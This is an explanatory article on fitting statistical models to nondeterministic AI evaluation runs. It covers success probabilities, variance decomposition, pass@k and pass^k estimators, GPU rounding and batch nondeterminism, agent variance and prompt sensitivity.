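# Fitting predictive models of AI behaviour from evaluation runs that do not repeat: identifiability and reproducibility

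## Evaluation runs, success probabilities and what a predictive model estimates

In an evaluation, an AI system attempts a set of tasks, a grader marks each attempt, and the evaluator reports a summary, usually the share of attempts that passed. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with grading rules. The tasks range from multiple-choice questions to long assignments for an agent, which is a language model that uses tools and acts over many steps.

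The same system can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Language models usually pick each piece of text at random from a probability distribution, and in agent work a small early difference can grow into a different plan. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve combinations of model, agent software and sampling setting ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A score from one run is therefore only one of a range of scores the same system could have received. Predicting what the system will do next requires a description of that range, which a statistical model provides.

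### From passes and failures to probabilities

The usual model starts from the single attempt. Let i number the tasks and let t number the repeats, where a repeat is one of several runs of the same system on the same task under the same stated settings. Write Yᵢₜ = 1 if the system passes task i in repeat t and Yᵢₜ = 0 if it fails. Then

Yᵢₜ = 1 with probability pᵢ, and Yᵢₜ = 0 with probability 1 − pᵢ.

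The success probability of task i, written pᵢ, is the share of repeats the system would pass if an evaluator ran the task an unlimited number of times under fixed settings. The evaluator can't observe pᵢ directly, but can estimate it with the observed pass rate cᵢ/n, where cᵢ is the number of passes in n repeats.

Success probabilities vary widely between tasks. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave three short programming problems that their model, Codex, solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The third would look impossible to most evaluators, because even with 100 repeats there is a 61% chance that every run fails.

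A success probability describes a task and a system together, and the system includes more than the model. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define it for a fixed model, environment, grader and harness (the software around the model that sends prompts, runs tools and collects answers). The sampling settings must be fixed too. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) tested the model Llama 3.1 8B on 756 reasoning questions. It scored 24.8% when it always chose the most probable next token (a word or word fragment) and averaged 29.0% over 50 randomly sampled answers per question. Both figures are valid, but they estimate different sets of pᵢ.

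The model has two assumptions: pᵢ stays constant across repeats, and the repeats are independent given pᵢ. The first fails if a provider updates the AI model halfway through the runs. Making the repeats independent takes some engineering. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 507 business workflows, such as refunds and booking changes. Their software restores the database to its starting state before every attempt. Without that step, an agent could find a refund left half done by the previous attempt, and its result would then depend on that attempt.

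A predictive model adds a rule that ties pᵢ to things the analyst knows in advance:

pᵢ = f(system, task, settings).

The simplest rule gives every task the same probability. At the other extreme, an analyst can estimate a separate pᵢ for each task from that task's repeats alone, which helps to forecast the next repeat but doesn't help with tasks the system has never tried. Most useful models lie between these extremes. They might let the probability of success fall as tasks get longer, rise with the system's general ability, and change with the prompt or harness. How much structure the rule needs depends on whether the analyst wants to forecast another repeat of an old task, a new task, a new system, or a new setting.

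### Two kinds of variance

Suppose a system attempts each of 100 tasks 5 times and passes 300 of the 500 attempts, for a mean success rate of 0.60. Suppose also that its true success probability is 1 on 30 of the tasks, 0.8 on another 30, 0.2 on another 30, and 0 on the remaining 10.

Some tasks are easier for this system than others, and the between-task variance measures by how much. It is the average squared distance of the success probabilities from their mean of 0.60:

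(30 × 0.4² + 30 × 0.2² + 30 × 0.4² + 10 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.144.

The run-to-run variance measures how much the outcome varies across runs of the same task. A pass-or-fail outcome with pass probability p has variance p(1 − p). This is zero for the 40 tasks the system always or never passes, and 0.16 for each of the other 60. The average over all 100 tasks is therefore 60 × 0.16 / 100 = 0.096.

The run-to-run variance and the between-task variance must add up to 0.24. An attempt picked at random from the 500, without regard to its task, passes with probability 0.60, so its variance is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. Part of that variance comes from not knowing which task was picked, and the rest would remain even if the task were known. If μ is the mean of the pᵢ, the run-to-run variance is μ minus the average of pᵢ², and the between-task variance is the average of pᵢ² minus μ². The average of pᵢ² cancels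 in the sum, leaving μ − μ², or μ(1 − μ). Zhang and colleagues use the same split for benchmark scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the between-task part data noise and the run-to-run part prediction noise.

An average score of 60% fixes the total variance of the pass/fail results at 0.24, but not how much of it is run-to-run variance. A system might pass every task with probability 0.6, in which case all of the variance is run-to-run. Another might pass the same 60 tasks out of 100 every time and always fail the other 40, which leaves no run-to-run variance. Real systems mix the two patterns, and the mixture depends on the tasks. Using 50 answers per question from four open models, Zhang and colleagues found that success probabilities were spread widely between 0 and 1 on three harder benchmarks but clustered near 0 and 1 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic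 problems.

Observed pass rates exaggerate the differences between tasks. In the example, a task with a true probability of 0.8 has about a one-in-three chance of passing all five repeats, which would give it an observed rate of 1. The true probabilities have a variance of 0.144, but the observed rates will on average have a variance of 0.144 + 0.096/5, or about 0.163. An analyst who wants the between-task variance has to subtract the extra 0.096/5.

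### Three things that may or may not repeat

"Reproducible" has no agreed meaning. *What does research reproducibility mean?* (Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis, 2016) describes the vocabulary as unsettled across the sciences, and AI evaluation has the same problem. People use the word for at least three different questions.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the term "bitwise replay" for reproducing the same output from the same input, token for token. It recommends bitwise replay for tracing bugs and for forensic audits, where the exact sequence matters.

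A new batch of runs can show the same success probabilities and the same spread of results, within a stated margin, even when exact replay fails. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that a system can have stable success rates under repeated sampling although its wording changes every time, and argues that exact replay is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of stability. For example, if an evaluator fixes the random seed and gets five identical repeats, the five carry no more information than one, and pᵢ under ordinary sampling is as uncertain as it was after the first run.

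Whether someone else would reach the same conclusion, for example that system A is better than system B, is a separate question from whether they would get the same data. Scientists can draw different conclusions from the same data, or the same conclusion from different data, as Scientifically Sound's *What does research reproducibility mean?* (2017) explains in its summary of the article by Goodman and colleagues. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested a ranking of eight open models by repeatedly drawing new sets of prompts at random from the original set and ranking the models again each time. The bottom two models kept their places in 99% and 86% of the redraws, the top two in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. The original ranking was therefore good evidence of which model was worst, but rather poor evidence of which was best.

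A study's analysis can be exactly repeatable even when its data collection is not. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026), the statistical analysis gives identical output each time it is run on the stored data, but the 320 language model calls that produced the data cannot be replayed exactly. The standard definitions fit such cases badly. The Association for Computing Machinery calls a result reproducible when an independent group obtains it with the original authors' materials, and replicable when the group obtains it with materials of its own. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (2025) points out that repeating a study of a commercial model may satisfy neither definition, because the model may have changed since the original study.

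Prediction depends on the distribution of outcomes, so an analyst can fit a good model to runs that never repeat token for token, as long as the underlying success probabilities stay the same. If those probabilities drift, replaying last month's transcripts exactly will not make the forecast accurate.

### The estimand comes first

The estimand is the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate. Analysts have to choose it before they choose a method, because the same 500 outcomes can be used to estimate several different quantities, each with its own formula and data requirements.

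Benchmark accuracy is a system's expected score on the particular tasks in the benchmark, which in the example is the average of the 100 values of pᵢ. Generalized accuracy is its expected score on the wider population of tasks from which the benchmark's tasks are assumed to come. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards institute NIST, sets out this distinction formally. The best simple estimate of both is 0.60, but the uncertainty about generalized accuracy is larger. With enough repeats, benchmark accuracy can be estimated to any precision, but no number of repeats on the original 100 tasks can rule out that a different 100 might have been harder.

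In Wang's example, two systems answer 100 true-or-false questions and give the same answers on every run, so there is no run-to-run variance. A gets 50 right and B gets 52. B is definitely better on those 100 questions, but the gap is negligible evidence about other questions of the same kind, because chance in which questions were chosen gives each score a standard deviation of about 5. Wang thinks performance on the specific questions is the right measure when those questions matter in themselves, as in a published driving test or a list of open problems in mathematics, but that most evaluations are meant to measure the underlying ability.

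That seems to describe what evaluators want, but generalized accuracy, unlike benchmark accuracy, requires a specified population of tasks and a benchmark that resembles a random sample from it. Benchmark designers often select tasks deliberately or write them in related groups. Milletarì and Kundu describe a population in which three quarters of the tasks have success probability 0.2 and one quarter have 0.8, so generalized accuracy is 0.35. If the proportions were swapped, it would be 0.65 with no change in the system. Running more attempts does not correct an unsuitable mix of tasks. If an analyst cannot specify the population, the data can support a claim about benchmark accuracy but not about generalized accuracy.

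The parameters that the data must determine also depend on the estimand. A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data from the given design would determine its value uniquely. The between-task variance is not identifiable when each task is run only once, because a system that has a 0.6 probability of passing each task would produce the same pattern of results as a system that always passes 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, however many tasks the evaluator added. A parameter is weakly identified if it is identifiable but the available data barely constrain its value. If the evaluator repeated only three of the 100 tasks, the design could in principle separate between-task variance from run-to-run variance, but three pairs of outcomes would be consistent with almost any split between them.

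### "Can it ever?" and "does it always?"

Averages leave out what many users care about. A programmer who can test each answer automatically is happy if one attempt in ten works. A customer waiting for a refund is not. Two quantities cover these cases. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a task with success probability pᵢ they are

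pass@k = 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k and pass^k = pᵢ^k,

and the figure for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. Chen and colleagues introduced the now standard estimator of pass@k for code. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k for customer-service agents.

Both estimators work by counting. Suppose a task had n repeats and c passes, and write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a, taking it as zero when b is larger than a. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n repeats. Of these, C(c, k) contain nothing but passes and C(n − c, k) contain nothing but failures. Hence, for one task,

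estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

and again the evaluator averages over tasks. The formulas require k to be no larger than n. Take a task with 3 passes in 5 repeats and k = 2. There are 10 pairs of repeats, of which 3 are double passes and 1 is a double failure, so pass^2 comes to 0.3 and pass@2 to 0.9.

Putting the observed rate straight into the probability formulas gives biased estimates, on average too high for pass^k and too low for pass@k. Here, the observed rate of 0.6 would give 0.36 for pass^k and 0.84 for pass@k. The bias arises because this method in effect lets the same repeat count twice, and Milletarì and Kundu note that drawing an old run again is not the same as obtaining a new independent one.

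A worse mistake is to apply the formulas to the benchmark's overall mean. With 0.60 for every task, pass^5 would be 0.08 and pass@5 would be 0.99. The actual mix of tasks in the example gives 0.40 and 0.80, because the system can be relied on for 30 of the tasks and has no chance on 10. One set of runs thus yields four answers:

| Question | Estimand | True value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| How well does it do here? | Benchmark accuracy | 0.60 |
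| How well would it do on similar tasks? | Generalized accuracy | 0.60 if the tasks are representative, with more uncertainty |
| Can it succeed at least once in five tries? | pass@5 | 0.80 |
| Does it succeed five times out of five? | pass^5 | 0.40 |

There is no entry for "Can it ever?" in the literal sense, which would be the share of tasks with a success probability above zero. That share can't be established from runs, because no finite number of failures proves that a probability is zero.

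The mean and the two variances are not enough to calculate these last two rows. They do determine the values for k = 2, which are 0.504 for pass^2 and 0.696 for pass@2. If the example instead had 24 tasks the system always passes, 40 it passes with probability 0.8, 20 with probability 0.2 and 16 it never passes, the mean would still be 0.60 and the variances would still be 0.144 and 0.096, but pass@5 would fall from 0.80 to 0.77. An analyst who wants to estimate pass@5 therefore needs to know more about the distribution of success probabilities than one who wants only the mean.

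The gaps are large in current systems. Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 workflows 20 times per model. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.50% of attempts and 47.53% of workflows all 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, passed 51.70% of attempts. It passed 89.35% of workflows at least once, but only 10.93% every time. The gap is also large with only three attempts. In *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools over several steps, Kimi-K3 had a pass@3 of 87.62% and a pass^3 of 58.82%.

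Whether an intervention appears to have worked can depend on the choice of estimand. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B further by reinforcement learning, and its mean success rose from 51.70% to 60.78%. When Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions on pass@5, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and on pass@20 the versions were almost indistinguishable. They think the training mostly made the model more likely to succeed on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

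## Why the same evaluation gives different results when nothing is changed

One cause of run-to-run variance is deliberate. At each step a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. The software running the model converts the logits into probabilities and draws a token at random. If ℓⱼ is the logit of token j and T is a setting called the temperature, then

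P(token j) = exp(ℓⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(ℓₖ/T).

A lower temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest logits. If there are only two likely tokens and the first has a logit higher by 1, the software picks the first 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so by convention the software then always picks the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

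On most systems, the same prompt can produce different text because the logits change slightly from run to run. This happens even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw, and with sampling from a fixed random seed.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

Computers store most fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, keeps seven binary digits after the leading 1. The numbers it can represent just above 1 are 1/128 (about 0.0078) apart.

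In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show that the total of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 can depend on the order in which a computer adds them. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078 because that is closer than 1. If the computer adds 0.0016 to 1 first, it gets 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In the 32-bit format FP32, which keeps 23 binary digits, both orders give the same result here, although other sums can still differ in their last digits.

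A model computes each logit by adding up thousands of products on a graphics processor (GPU), whose many cores work in parallel. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues, September 2025) disputes a common explanation, also given by Yuan and colleagues, that the order of addition changes because the cores finish at unpredictable times. Repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times gives exactly the same bits each time, and a model's usual calculation has no step whose result depends on which core finishes first.

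He's explanation is that the order of the additions depends on the batch, the set of requests that a server processes together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two cores and a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the batch contains only that row, the GPU splits it between the cores and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains four rows, there is enough work to give each core whole rows, and the sum becomes ((a + b) + c) + d. The last digits of one request's logits can therefore depend on how many other requests arrived at the same time. Those requests come from other users on a commercial service, and from other tasks in the evaluation on an evaluator's own machine, where the batch changes size as some tasks finish early.

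These tiny differences usually have no effect, because one token is much more probable than the rest. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap between the highest and second-highest logits at 2.6 million positions in text from three models. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model. But at about 1% of positions it was below 0.1, which makes the leading token at most about 10% more probable than the runner-up. Moving a model to a different type of GPU shifted the gap by a median of 0.063 in BF16. If a shift favours the runner-up and is larger than the gap, the runner-up becomes the most probable token. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one configuration, while on another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

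One flip is enough to change the rest of the text, because the model computes every later token from the text so far. If each token has a probability q of flipping, then

P(at least one flip in L tokens) = 1 − (1 − q)^L.

Cooper and colleagues' measurements imply that q, the chance of divergence at each token, is roughly 0.3% for a change of GPU type in BF16. At that rate, a 300-token answer has a 59% chance of diverging and a 1,000-token answer a 95% chance. This calculation crudely treats tokens as independent, but Cooper and colleagues' fuller version predicted divergence rates typically within a factor of about 1.5 of the measured ones. Models that write long chains of reasoning before answering will therefore almost always diverge.

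### How much greedy decoding varies

Thinking Machines Lab sampled 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at temperature 0, each 1,000 tokens long. There were 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

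The lab then replaced the GPU programs (kernels) with batch-invariant versions, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 completions were then identical. This is strong evidence that batch size caused the variation in this test, but weaker evidence that it affects evaluation scores, since a grader would probably give both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace the same mark.

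Yuan and colleagues compared the scores of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, using greedy decoding. They tested each model in twelve configurations, which combined two types of GPU, either two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated the comparison in BF16, FP32 and FP16, a 16-bit format with a ten-bit fraction.

Yuan and colleagues found the largest effect in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, on the 30 problems of the AIME'24 mathematics competition. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the twelve configurations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. In their abstract, they describe this as "up to 9% variation", which understates it, because the gap between the best and worst configurations must be larger than the standard deviation. But each AIME problem is worth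 3.3 points, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points.

Answer length varied too. For a typical AIME problem, the standard deviation of that model's output length across configurations was about 9,200 tokens in BF16. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write out long reasoning, it was about 211 tokens, although its answers were also capped at 2,048 tokens, compared with 32,768 for the reasoning models. Researchers testing whether a method shortens a model's reasoning could easily mistake this variation for an effect.

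When Yuan and colleagues separated the effects of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, they found no clear pattern in accuracy, so an analyst can't correct a score for its hardware by adding a fixed amount. Token probabilities did fluctuate somewhat more when batches were smaller or when the GPU was an A100 rather than an L40S.

They also argue that rounding makes evaluations at ordinary temperatures less reproducible, but the evidence for this is less convincing. On AIME with 16 sampled runs per configuration, the reasoning model's mean accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six configurations in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 runs the order reversed, at 0.37 in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32. Sampling alone would produce spreads of about this size. With the run-to-run variance of 0.096 from the 100-task example, 30 problems run 16 times each give a standard deviation of √(0.096/480),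 or 1.4 points, and 64 runs give 0.7. Rounding errors can change which sample a given seed produces, but these figures don't show that they change the distribution the samples come from.

### What identical output costs

The simplest remedy is to calculate in FP32, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that this doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before using them. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and outputs diverged on fewer than 3.4% of problems.

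Higher precision makes flips rarer but does not eliminate them. Cooper and colleagues found that near-ties become rarer only in proportion to the gap between the top two scores, so cutting rounding error tenfold cuts flips about tenfold. They compared greedy outputs across three GPU types on twelve pairings of model and benchmark. In ordinary BF16, outputs differed between GPU types on 31% to 100% of problems. LayerCast reduced this to at most 0.51%. Cooper and colleagues' own system, ReproFuse, fixes the order of addition in most of the model's calculations, and its outputs differed on only one problem. It was also 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

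Batch-invariant kernels deal with the variation on a single type of hardware, but they are slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's first version, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 with a better attention kernel. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, have since added such deterministic modes. Zhao and colleagues still measured more than double the usual latency and up to 74% lower throughput. Their system, CoRun, keeps the fast standard kernels but processes each prompt alone and then pads the batch to a constant size, so the order of addition stays the same. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant kernels. It doesn't guarantee the same output on a different type of GPU or a different software version.

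Making one request's output deterministic can also slow down service for other users of the same server. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which one request needing deterministic output joined a batch of ordinary ones. The whole batch had to switch to the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%.

An inference engine's deterministic mode may still produce different logits for the same text. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang by checking whether the logits stayed bit-for-bit identical when the server handled the same text in different ways. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations passed every test. With Gemma 3 4B, all four failed in every category. When only the batch changed, between 193 and 256 of 296 comparisons matched. A mismatch in the logits may not change any token, but an evaluator who needs exact replay should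 test the mode on the model in question. Vosti, the formally verified engine that Qin and colleagues built, matched on all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It runs only on one GPU and is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

### Agents at temperature 0

An agent produces long outputs and acts on its surroundings, so small differences have more chances to grow. Bjarnason and colleagues tested twelve combinations of three models, two agent programs and two temperatures. They used the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which require an agent to fix a reported problem in a real software project, and collected 60,000 trajectories, or complete records of an agent's work on a task. Two of the models ran on the researchers' own servers, and the third, Devstral-2, ran through its developer's commercial service.

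The table gives the mean percentage of tasks solved, with the standard deviation across the ten runs. The recommended temperatures were 0.6 for Qwen3-32B, 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.2 for Devstral-2.

| Model | Agent software | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
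| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Temperature 0 never reduced the spread, and in four of the six pairings the spread was larger. The increases may be chance, since a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter. But a nominally deterministic setting should reduce the spread sharply, and there is no sign that it did. The spreads are also about what we would expect if each task passed or failed independently. With a run-to-run variance of 0.096 per task, the score of one run on 500 tasks has a standard deviation of √(0.096/500), or 1.4 percentage points.

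Temperature 0 lowered the scores of one model, DeepSWE-preview, by 11 points with nano-agent and 15 with R2E-Gym. An evaluator who chose greedy decoding to make results repeatable would have got scores that still varied and that badly underestimated the model as people normally run it.

Bjarnason and colleagues report that repeated runs typically first differed within the first 1% of a trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1 and 56 at temperature 0. In one example, two greedy runs of Qwen3-32B on a task in the Django web framework agreed for 93 tokens of reasoning. The first run then wrote "Let me search" and went on to search a single file. It put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program, and it failed the task. The second run wrote "Let me check", went on to search the whole directory, and passed.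 A lower temperature postpones the split, but 99% of the agent's work still comes after it, so the runs can still reach different results.

The runs differed mostly in which tasks the agent solved. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but it solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5), a gap of 37.4 points. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent, pass@5 was 76.2% and pass^5 was 49.1%, a gap of 27.1 points. Bjarnason and colleagues' introduction gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between the best and worst cases, but in their results that number is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5. Devstral-2 with R2E-Gym had this gain at temperature 0, a supposedly deterministic setting, where it solved about 35% of tasks on one attempt and about 60% at least once in five.

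### Tools, machines and graders

Some of the variation at temperature 0 may come from the tools and machines used in the evaluation rather than the model. A search tool can return its results in a different order, or a download can fail. A test suite that normally finishes in time can exceed its time limit because another job has slowed the machine, and an agent that needs slightly more memory than its container allows will crash on only some attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues name tool execution and timing as possible sources of variation, but their experiment can't separate the effects of these from those of rounding.

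Hidden inputs can change too. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. Cooper and colleagues noticed that when a set of supposedly identical runs continued past midnight, the prompts changed. This alone made outputs diverge on up to 37.6% of prompts, and it looked like hardware noise until they fixed the date.

Such failures affect a model of pᵢ differently depending on whether they occur independently. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of an infrastructure failure, every pᵢ is multiplied by 0.95. A task the agent would otherwise always solve then has a 77% chance of passing five times out of five. If a slow server instead causes many tasks to fail in the same run, the outcomes are no longer independent, and the spread of whole-run scores will be wider than the 1.4 points calculated above. Comparing the observed spread with the calculated one is an easy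 way to check for shared failures. To measure tool noise directly, an evaluator can replay an agent's recorded commands several times in fresh copies of the environment and see whether the results differ.

Graders add their own errors. SWE-bench Verified marks answers by running tests, and a test that depends on timing can reject a correct solution. A language model used as a grader is subject to the same sampling and rounding as the system it grades. If a grader wrongly fails a correct attempt with probability f and wrongly passes an incorrect one with probability h, the recorded success probability is

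pᵢ(1 − f) + (1 − pᵢ)h.

If both of the grader's error rates are 5% in the 100-task example, and the errors are independent from one repeat to the next, the mean score barely moves, from 0.60 to 0.59. But the run-to-run variance rises from 0.096 to 0.125, and pass^5 falls from 0.40 to 0.31, because tasks the system always solves no longer always pass. An evaluator who checks only that the grader gets the average right will miss these errors. Grading the same stored answers several times reveals them, because any disagreement must come from the grader, but it won't reveal mistakes the grader repeats every time.

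### The case for and against deterministic runs

Repeating a deterministic run, like repeating a run with a fixed seed, adds no information. In the 100-task example, the score from a single run has a standard deviation of √(0.096/100), or 3.1 points, around the true 60%. A deterministic run might therefore settle on 55% or 65%, and a change of GPU or a reworded prompt could produce a different number. If the deployed system runs at an ordinary temperature on a busy server, its users will see the whole distribution, from which the evaluator has measured a single draw. A repeatable output can also be wrong. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that returned only zeros would be deterministic.

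Another objection is that deterministic inference is slower. If it halves throughput, the same computing time would be enough for two ordinary runs, and averaging them would halve the run-to-run part of the variance of the mean score. At the 74% loss of throughput that Zhao and colleagues measured, there would be time for nearly four. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend several sampled runs with error bars where the budget allows, and FP32 for anyone who has to rely on a single greedy run.

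Debugging and audits still require exact replay. Cooper and colleagues also cite automated software testing, where identical outputs let a developer tell a real change in behaviour from numerical noise. Exact agreement can also help training. In a reinforcement learning experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed partway through because of small numerical differences between the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them. Making the two agree exactly prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction.

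Deterministic runs can also make a comparison between two versions of a system more precise. Suppose a developer repairs a tool that the agent uses on only 10 of the 100 tasks. With ordinary sampling, the difference between one run before the repair and one run after it has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.096/100), or 4.4 points, mostly from tasks that the repair cannot affect. With deterministic runs, the other 90 tasks give identical results and add nothing to the difference. If the remaining ten have the average run-to-run variance, the standard deviation falls to 1.4 points. This advantage disappears when the change affects every task, as a new system prompt does, because the two versions then receive different text from the first token and their trajectories diverge as two random runs would.

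An evaluator can use sampling and still replay runs exactly. CoRun ties the random numbers to each request, so the same prompt and seed give the same sampled text whatever else the server is doing. Running each task with five different seeds gives five draws from the distribution, and the evaluator can replay any of them to see what went wrong.

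## How prompts, agent settings and training seeds change the result

Rounding and random sampling change a score even when the evaluator leaves the set-up alone. The evaluator can also change the wording of the prompt, the time an agent has to work, the harness that runs the agent and, if they train models, the random seed used in training. Statisticians call each of these a factor. An analyst can fix a factor at one setting or sample several, and this choice determines what the prediction covers.

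### Fixing a factor or sampling it

Suppose an evaluator writes ten paraphrases of one prompt. Averaged over unlimited repeats, the system would score 52, 55, 57, 58, 60, 60, 62, 63, 65 and 68% on the 100 tasks. These scores have a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points.

The evaluator could fix the prompt at one paraphrase and run every task five times. If the run-to-run variance is still 0.096, the 500 attempts give the accuracy under that paraphrase with a standard error of 1.4 points, but the prediction holds only for that wording. An evaluator who picked the worst paraphrase would report about 52% with a narrow margin of error, and most people who phrased the request differently would get better results.

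Alternatively, the evaluator could treat the paraphrases as a sample of all the ways people might word the request. The accuracy under wording j is then

aⱼ = μ + uⱼ,

where μ is the average over all wordings and uⱼ is a random departure with variance σᵤ². If the evaluator spreads N attempts evenly over J wordings, the estimate of μ has a variance of about

σᵤ²/J + 0.096/N.

With 50 attempts for each of the ten paraphrases, the standard error is 2.0 points. With all 500 attempts on one paraphrase, it is 5.0 points, and unlimited repeats would only reduce it to 4.8, because repeats shrink the second term and leave the first alone. A forecast for a single new wording has a standard error of 5.2 points even after the evaluator has sampled ten. (The formula ignores any tendency of a wording to suit some tasks better than others, which would add a little error.)

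If a company's product uses exactly these ten paraphrases as its templates, there are no other wordings to generalize to, so the first term disappears and the standard error for their average is 1.4 points again. Otherwise, the settings must plausibly represent some wider population, as tasks must, and paraphrases written by a language model may represent real users badly.

Published error bars often leave such factors out. NIST acknowledges in draft guidance, quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), that an analysis may not account statistically for prompt format or the task environment, although both can shift the results.

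### Has prompt sensitivity shrunk?

According to *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that changing only superficial formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, shifted scores by up to 76 points on some tasks. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. To address this sensitivity, Polo and colleagues (2024) developed PromptEval, which estimates the whole distribution of accuracy across prompts.

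Some of the variation in scores across prompts comes from the grading method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when the grader compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer option. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when another language model judged the written answers. On mathematics problems, where the rule-based grader already recognized equivalent expressions, it and the language model judge gave similarly stable results.

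A stable average can hide changes on individual tasks. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. On 73% of the questions, the answers from all 12 prompt templates got the same mark. They take this as evidence that wording hardly matters, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the figure was only 52%. Gains on some questions evidently cancelled losses on others, so prompt wording is a bigger concern for an analyst predicting success on a particular task than for one predicting the mean.

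Models from 2025 still lose accuracy when prompts contain mistakes. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions without changing their meaning. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the worst alteration of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. "Padding" means stray characters around the prompt, and "added context" includes personas and emotional phrases.

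| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

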